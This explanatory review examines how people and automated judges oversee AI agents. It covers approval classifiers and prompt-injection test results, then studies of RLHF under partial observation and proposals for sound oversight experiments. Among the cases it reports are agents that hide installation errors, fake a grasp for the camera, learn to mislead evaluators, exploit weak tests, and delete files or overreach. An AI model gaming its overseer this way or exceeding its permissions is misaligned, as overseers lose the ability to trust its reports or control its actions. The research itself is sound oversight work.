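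An independent test suggests that vague requests are a serious weakness of Claude Code's auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a benchmark by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, with 128 scenarios about jobs such as deleting old branches or restarting services. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (20%). Its balanced accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

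That result doesn't necessarily contradict the company's 17% miss rate, because the benchmark focuses on requests that leave unclear what the user has permitted. It also counts every action, including edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier, so some of the misses may be actions the classifier never checked. The agent also ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even so, a company whose staff often give short, vague instructions shouldn't expect an 83% detection rate.

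Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This gives a person the final say in those cases, but it doesn't help with actions that the classifier wrongly labels safe.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but worries more about hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads. Trajectory Labs tested such attacks for Anthropic in July 2026, running 72 scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, a comparable mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

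Most of the gap between the companies seems to come from the agents' models. With no approval step, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the recent Claude models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The approval step made a large difference for Codex, but for Claude there were almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the current rate may be different.

### When the command doesn't reveal its effect

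Some commands do harm that isn't apparent from their text or the user's request. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a program called "tool". Auto mode allowed the agent to run the program, which also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In a second case, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables.

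The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and showing the judge a report of what it changed. In the first case, the report included a diff showing that the source code was gone. In the second, it showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The judge blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to do each job.

On the paper's benchmark, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw trace, and approval took about three seconds with or without the report. The two cases show how a report of effects can reveal harm that the command hides, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

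### What people look at in practice

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because they could approve important actions and stop the agent at any time. Passi and Singh (2026) object in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell that the agent has gone wrong. They observed researchers in a computational biology laboratory testing whether agents could do ordinary lab work.

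The researchers set tasks, let the agents run without continuous monitoring, and then examined the outputs, logs and failures. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its final figures fell within the accepted range, so an automatic check would have passed them. The team had to review how the agent had reached the figures to find that it had used a single fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group.

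The lead researcher, called Ryo in the report, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with a different fly.

However, reading everything is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. Someone who read all of them might still not learn why one agent had accepted another's answer.

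Ryo instead looked for quick ways to spot a common kind of mistake. When an agent had to work out whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air, he first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it didn't, something had already gone wrong and there was no point in checking the later steps. He also liked using a simple speed threshold to decide when a leg was moving, because he could see it on the graph and check it against the data.

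This kind of spot check depends on knowing the subject, and a general-purpose display is unlikely to show the right graph unless the user asks for it. The evidence also comes from one laboratory whose staff were there to evaluate agents, so we can't infer from it how often other users check their agents' work this carefully.

Even a well-chosen check can miss a small error. Some of the laboratory's software numbers video frames from zero and some from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting the frame numbers, every label will be off by one frame, but the code will still run and the graph will still show the leg movements alternating.

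## What happens when an agent is trained on the verdicts of an overseer with a partial view?

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object using human judgments rather than a written definition of a grasp. A person compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long according to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. A program turned these choices into a reward, which the hand was trained to maximize. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand learned to move in front of the object instead of grasping it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

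The robot hand tried many movements, people approved of some that looked like grasping, and training made those more common. This could happen without the hand having any information about the camera. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

### How a judging error becomes an incentive

When the reward is an overseer's verdict, a failure the overseer misses earns as much as a success, so training encourages both. An overseer can't detect a fault that leaves its view unchanged, as the support-desk study showed, so training can't discourage that fault. For example, a support agent that saved work by skipping the eligibility check would still get the full reward from a judge that reads only replies, as long as it wrote the right reply.

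Some judges prefer a false report to an honest one. Advani compared judges' scores for failed episodes in which the agent claimed success with their scores for failed episodes in which it didn't. In all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the judge usually rated the honest failure worse. Advani didn't train an agent on these scores, but doing so would push a failing agent towards claiming success.

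### The return that the overseer believes in

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical analysis of how an overseer's partial view affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the robot hand and later ChatGPT. In the paper's model, the agent knows the true state of its environment, but the overseer sees only observations, such as a log, and uses them to form a belief about what happened.

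Let s be what happened in an episode and O(s) what the overseer saw of it. The true return G(s) is the total reward the episode deserves by the overseer's own values. The return that the overseer believes in is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum covers everything that might have happened, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the overseer gives to s′ after seeing O(s). Standard RLHF assumes that the overseer saw everything. It therefore trains the agent to maximise G_obs instead of G.

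The overseer overestimates an episode if G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates it if G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a trained agent can differ from the truly best one, on average over its episodes:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the overseer overestimates the trained agent more than the best one, and believes that it does better.
- **Overjustification:** the overseer underestimates the trained agent less than the best one, but the trained agent's true return is lower. It has given up some real value to make a better impression.

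"Deceptive" implies no intention here. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and training on G_obs picks an inferior agent over the best one, that agent must show at least one of these errors. This follows because the average believed return equals the average true return, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. If an agent looks better than the best one but is really worse, its overestimate must be larger than the best agent's or its underestimate smaller.

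### Hidden error messages, with numbers

In the paper's main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the graphics card. It can suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. The overseer reads only the log.

Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the overseer thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

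| What happened | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error visible | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The believed return of −2 is the average of −5 and 1. The agent's three options then compare as follows:

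| What the agent does | Average true return | Average believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

The best choice is to leave errors visible, but training selects hiding them. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5.

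Hiding errors benefits the agent as long as the overseer rates a silent log above a visible error, which is worth −4. If the overseer thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability q, the log is worth 1 − 6q, so hiding errors stops benefiting the agent only when q exceeds 5/6. An overseer who was 80% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure would still train the agent to hide errors.

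Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the overseer's suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but the overseer values the silent log at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors visible looks best to the overseer, who correctly values it at −2.5. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. This behavior is called overjustification, and here it lowers the true return by 3.5 points.

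These results assume that the overseer's level of suspicion stays fixed while the agent changes. An overseer who learned that the agent always hides errors would take silence as proof of failure, and hiding them would no longer help the agent. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between believed and true returns disappears if the overseer knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, conditions they consider unrealistic. Real overseers might still correct some of their beliefs by inspecting a few episodes in full.

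### When can a model of the overseer's beliefs repair the training?

If developers know what the overseer concludes from each observation, they can treat the verdict as a judgment of what the overseer thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this to the robot hand. If a person approved of a clip because they believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that grasping is good, and training should reward real grasps.

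This works if only one set of returns fits the feedback, apart from a constant added to all of them. It can fail if a different set of returns would leave the overseer's believed return unchanged for each thing they might see.

The hidden-error example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only the average value of those two outcomes. Suppose the overseer thinks they are equally likely. Both are actually worth 11, but the feedback would be the same if success were worth 21 when the agent suppressed errors and 1 when it didn't. An agent trained on those values would hide errors even though the model of the overseer's beliefs was correct. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of this case, the agent continued to hide errors.

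In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and the log reports success only if the agent requests a long version that the overseer would rather not read. A log with no success message is ambiguous here too, but feedback on other episodes determines the value of each possibility. Modelling the overseer's beliefs therefore led to the best behaviour. It did so in three of the four simulated cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

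When there is no such ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The harder problem is getting a belief model, because nobody can list the probability that a person gives to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré simplify this by modelling beliefs about features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They suggest using large AI models to help, but haven't tested this.

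Developers can also improve what the overseer sees, as OpenAI did with the white lines. *RLHS* (2025) proposes doing this for chatbots that give advice, by having evaluators rate the advice only after they see a simulation of what happens when a user follows it.

### Did models learn to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models (7 billion parameters each) to answer questions about long stories or write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. They could read the story or run the program on their own tests.

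Having people judge every training attempt would have been too expensive, so the reward came from automatic substitutes. For stories, these were reward models trained to imitate human judgments. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Missed failures before training | Missed failures after training |
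|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the model's answers more convincing but hardly more correct. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier.

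A later critique casts serious doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models never received the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The training code also truncated the story given to the model being trained, which made 86% to 88% of questions unanswerable.

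In a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable way to study an overseer with a very limited view, but a model that can't read the story can't learn to answer correctly, whatever the overseer sees.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Both the model and its overseer could now read the story, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the overseer's better view. When they withheld the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, although it had fallen in their replication of the original setup. The missing stories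 therefore don't fully explain the original result.

They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment. When they checked the programming data, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training can teach an agent to exploit the limits of what people check.

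*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern using different tests. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, but on one benchmark the model made more unverified claims and used more evasive wording.

### Does a more accurate judge produce a better agent?

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this on phone tasks as part of MobileJudgeBench. They trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter agent, each with a different source of reward. One copy was rewarded by the rule-based checker built into the AndroidWorld benchmark. The other three were rewarded by the team's simple judge, which sees up to 48 screenshots and ran on a different model for each copy. The checker then scored all four agents.

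The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall on 205 human-labelled AndroidWorld episodes. The last three columns show the trained agents' success rates.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Missed failures | False alarms | Easy tasks, best version | All tasks, best version | All tasks, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 1% | 13% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
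| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 9% | 6% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 3% | 24% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 14% | 6% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate sources of reward produced better agents. But the comparison covered only four sources, apparently with one training run each, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The checker also had an advantage, because its agent trained on the same signal the researchers used for the final scores.

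GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges but made different errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts did better because GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures. That fits the argument in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) that accepting a failure can select a bad agent, while a false alarm only leads to a retry or a discarded attempt. However, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. False alarms also seem to matter in training, since GPT-5.2 missed fewer failures than GPT-5 mini but produced a weaker agent, perhaps because it withheld the reward from a quarter of correct episodes.

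The three judges saw the same kind of evidence, so the experiment shows how judging errors carry over into training, but not how a narrower view would affect the agent. The error rates also come from other agents' episodes, and a judge may become less accurate on the trained agent's work as that agent learns what the judge accepts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) calls keeping judges reliable under sustained training an open problem.

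The survey describes two partial remedies. WebRL keeps training its reward model on the current agent's episodes, and ZeroGUI rewards an episode only if a judge approves it every time it is asked. Stricter voting also rejects more successes. When Wang and colleagues combined their six judge designs, all running on GPT-5 mini, requiring five approvals instead of three raised precision from 90.0% to 95.1% but lowered the share of successes accepted from 93.3% to 67.4%. Asking a judge again also can't reveal a fault that none of the screenshots show.

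## Which experimental views come closest to oversight in use?

Participants in an experiment can see what an overseer sees without working under the same conditions. A programmer who approves commands all afternoon may see the same prompt as a volunteer in a study, but the volunteer has no other work to do and expects problems. The table lists the closest experiment for each of six kinds of overseer.

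| Overseer in use | Closest experimental condition | What the experiment leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User approving one action | Paid testers, busy coding, who met one dangerous command among ordinary prompts | The testers' own files weren't at risk |
| User returning to a finished task | People judging a web agent's answer with its trace and a browser | The questions weren't their own, and half the answers were wrong |
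| Code reviewer | Maintainers judging AI-written patches to their own projects | They couldn't run the usual checks or ask the agent for changes |
| Automatic approver | Anthropic's tests of its classifier, with the same view as in the product | Overreach that nobody noticed |
| Auditor after an incident | Judges looking for the decisive step in the log of a failed run | The auditor's access to staff, other records and the live system |
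| Judge that supplies training rewards | Judges of phone tasks whose verdicts trained an agent | Any change of view, since all the judges saw the same kind of evidence |

The testers' situation is realistic for a user approving one action, but Hossain and colleagues provide better evidence about what a prompt should contain, because they compared four displays and counted false alarms. Some users see less than anyone in these experiments did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect.

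A returning user who reads only the agent's message is in the same position as Mohammadi's final-answer judge, while one who opens the trace is closer to the participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*.

An auditor already knows that something went wrong and needs to find out where and why. Whenever Mohammadi's step-checking judge detected a fault in a step the agent had taken, it named the right step (209 of 209 cases). But it gave the wrong type of fault in 74 of its 257 detections, which could mislead an auditor about the cause. Real auditors may also lack a full log. Only 20% of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

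### What happens when failures are rare?

Three quarters of the episodes at Mohammadi's support desk were faulty, and half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study broke the user's rules. Failures are probably much rarer in most real work, and this changes how far anyone can trust an alarm. If p is the share of episodes that are faulty, r the judge's recall and f its false alarm rate, then

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

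Suppose that 50 of 1,000 episodes are faulty. The table applies the error rates from Mohammadi's main experiment:

| Judge | Faulty episodes flagged | Correct episodes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (61% recall, 33% false alarms) | 31 of 50 | 314 of 950 | 9% |
| Every step (86% recall, no false alarms, as observed) | 43 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 100% |
| Every step (86% recall, 3.6% false alarms, the upper limit) | 43 of 50 | 34 of 950 | about 55% |

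The final-answer judge flags 345 episodes, of which 31 are faulty. A random sample of 345 episodes would include about 17 faulty ones. If a person spent 15 minutes on each false alarm, as reviewers did on mismatched recordings in *AgentHorizon*, reviewing all 314 would take nearly 80 hours.

The step-checking judge is clearly better, but 100 correct episodes are too few to show whether its alarms would nearly always be right or would be wrong almost half the time. If 10 episodes in 1,000 were faulty, its precision would fall to 19% at the upper limit of its false-alarm rate. If 50 in 1,000 were faulty, a developer would need about 735 correct test episodes with no false alarms to be confident of 90% precision.

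Even that holds only if the test episodes resemble real ones. At the step-checking judge's error rates on the 60 episodes that a model ran itself, it would flag 23 faulty and 81 correct episodes in 1,000, a precision of 22%. That sample is tiny and its labels are incomplete, so the true precision could be much higher.

By the same calculation, if 50 of 1,000 requests broke the rules, only 22% to 23% of refusals by Hossain and colleagues' human reviewers would be right, whichever of the four displays they saw. Reviewers with the short description would refuse about 23 improper requests and 79 proper ones, while those with the consequence display would refuse about 38 and 135. The consequence display would prevent more harm, but a refusal would be no more likely to be right. Error rates may also change when violations are rare, since reviewers who seldom find one may stop looking.

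Low precision matters less when a false alarm does little harm. If 10 of every 10,000 actions overstepped what the user wanted, then at the error rates Anthropic reported in March 2026, its classifier would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless actions. Only 17% of its blocks would be right. But Anthropic says a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed, so a false alarm often leads to just one retry. An alarm that starts an investigation needs to be right much more often.

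### How do laboratory conditions change the task?

Study participants know they're supposed to judge the agent's work, but in their own work even people who are careful by habit don't always do this. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues they carefully review most or all AI-written code, 61% also often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports, but they suggest that recruiting careful programmers wouldn't make an experiment on approvals realistic.

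Time limits can make a task harder or easier than it is in use. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study had about five minutes per answer. A user might spend an hour checking an expensive booking, or glance at the result of a routine search for five seconds. Participants also had free access to the website, which can be less useful in use because the page may have changed since the agent saw it.

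Another problem with planted faults is that the correct episodes are artificial too. After the main experiment, Mohammadi wrote a rule requiring the agent to make its calls in the scripted order. The rule caught all 50 redundant lookups and raised no false alarms on 100 scripted correct episodes, but it flagged 27 of the 47 model-run episodes that the other checks had passed. Some flags may have been deserved, because in 17 of those episodes the agent handed a case over without checking eligibility. Still, a real agent can do a job acceptably in many ways besides the scripted one.

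Most experiments also need one right answer, but users' standards can shift. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when asked. The study counts these approved actions as overreach that got through, but a real user might welcome some unrequested help. The experiment can't show whether an approval was careless or reflected a change of mind.

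Finally, many of the agents tested are weaker than those now in use. The Magentic-UI runs used GPT-5, and the newest model in METR's study of maintainers was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better agents should make fewer mistakes on the same tasks, so a larger share of alarms should be false, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to see. An overseer whose display reveals a guessed ticket price might still miss a subtle error in a longer piece of work.

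### Can anyone measure reviewers in their ordinary work?

Company and project records can show how much people review. A study by He and colleagues covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covered 224 organisations. Both studies can show that a change received no human review, but nobody independently checked which changes were faulty, so the records can't show the rate of missed failures. Reports of damaged files document failures that got through, but not how many a reviewer stopped.

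*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test that could fill this gap. The tester adds harmless but materially wrong proposals to a reviewer's normal queue and blocks them before they take effect. The share the reviewer approves directly measures missed failures. The company would also record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If reviewers approve almost everything without looking, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it has under the company's policy.

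Such a test also needs unaltered proposals, and someone to recheck a sample of those that reviewers reject. Otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The planted proposals should be rare, because reviewers who expect one every hour may become more careful than usual.

### What does a rich view look like?

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a system that gives human judges an unusually full view of agents' work. Users submit real tasks, and two agents attempt each one at the same time on identical virtual desktops. A judge sees the task and both attempts side by side, without knowing which agent made which. The judge can replay each attempt step by step, read the final messages and open the delivered files. The judge then chooses one attempt, declares a tie, calls both unacceptable or declines to judge.

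In an invented example, a user asks two agents to find an economy seat on a nonstop flight to New York on a particular date and report the fare, but stop before payment. One agent does this, while the other selects a flight with a stop. A judge could use the replay to check the itinerary even if that agent's final message didn't mention the stop.

This display is closest to what a user sees when returning to a finished task with plenty of time to inspect it. But such a user normally has only one attempt to look at, and has to decide whether it is good enough, not which of two is better. CoArena records "both unacceptable" as a separate answer, but its ratings treat that answer as a tie, so an agent could top the leaderboard and still fail often.

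Kovuru and Jannu point out that whether a result is acceptable often depends on who asked for it. Yet CoArena drops the vote of the person who submitted the task if an independent judge votes. This reduces bias but can discard the best-informed opinion. CoArena also removes votes cast too quickly for the judge to have read both results. This should improve the ratings, but it makes the judges less like hurried users. All the numbers in the paper are illustrative, so there is no evidence yet on how many errors people catch with this display.

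CoArena also turns failed attempts into training tasks with automatic graders, so training could reward errors that the graders miss. In the flight example, the grader requires a nonstop itinerary and no payment step. As described, it would accept a nonstop flight on the wrong date. CoArena checks that each grader rejects the original failure and accepts a reference attempt, but neither check would expose this gap.

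### How should a sound experiment work?

A better experiment would borrow the support desk's paired design and use a wider range of tasks, current agents and several kinds of overseer:

1. Collect episodes that agents produced on real tasks, and have experts with full access label them. Add planted faults, each with its correct counterpart, and report the natural and planted faults separately.
2. Show the same episodes under every view, from the final answer alone to full access to the environment. A model can judge each episode afresh under every view. A person would remember it, so each participant should see an episode only once, with the views rotated between participants.
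3. Combine every view with at least two instructions, such as judging the result and checking each step. Any gain from the wording then can't pass for a gain from the evidence.
4. Give every condition the same total time or computation, including the time spent reading. Run some conditions without a limit as well, because a full log may help only an overseer who has time to use it.
5. Report missed failures and false alarms separately for each type of fault, and say whether the fault was visible in the view. Calculate precision for several plausible failure rates.
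6. Publish the predictions and the planned analysis beforehand, as Mohammadi did for the comparison of views and instructions.

Comparisons between displays need a further control, because a new display may add facts as well as rearrange them. Hossain and colleagues controlled for this well by giving the log and the consequence display identical facts. But with 120 improper requests per display, their study was too small to show reliably whether the two displays differ. An experiment would need about 460 per display for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they found, and more than that because each person makes several decisions.

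If only one request in 20 were improper, testing each display on 460 improper requests would take 9,200 decisions. Anthropic needed 1,053 paid testers to collect 1,053 decisions about a dangerous command. It would be cheaper to compare displays first in a study where failures are common, then test the best one or two by planting rare faults in ordinary work.
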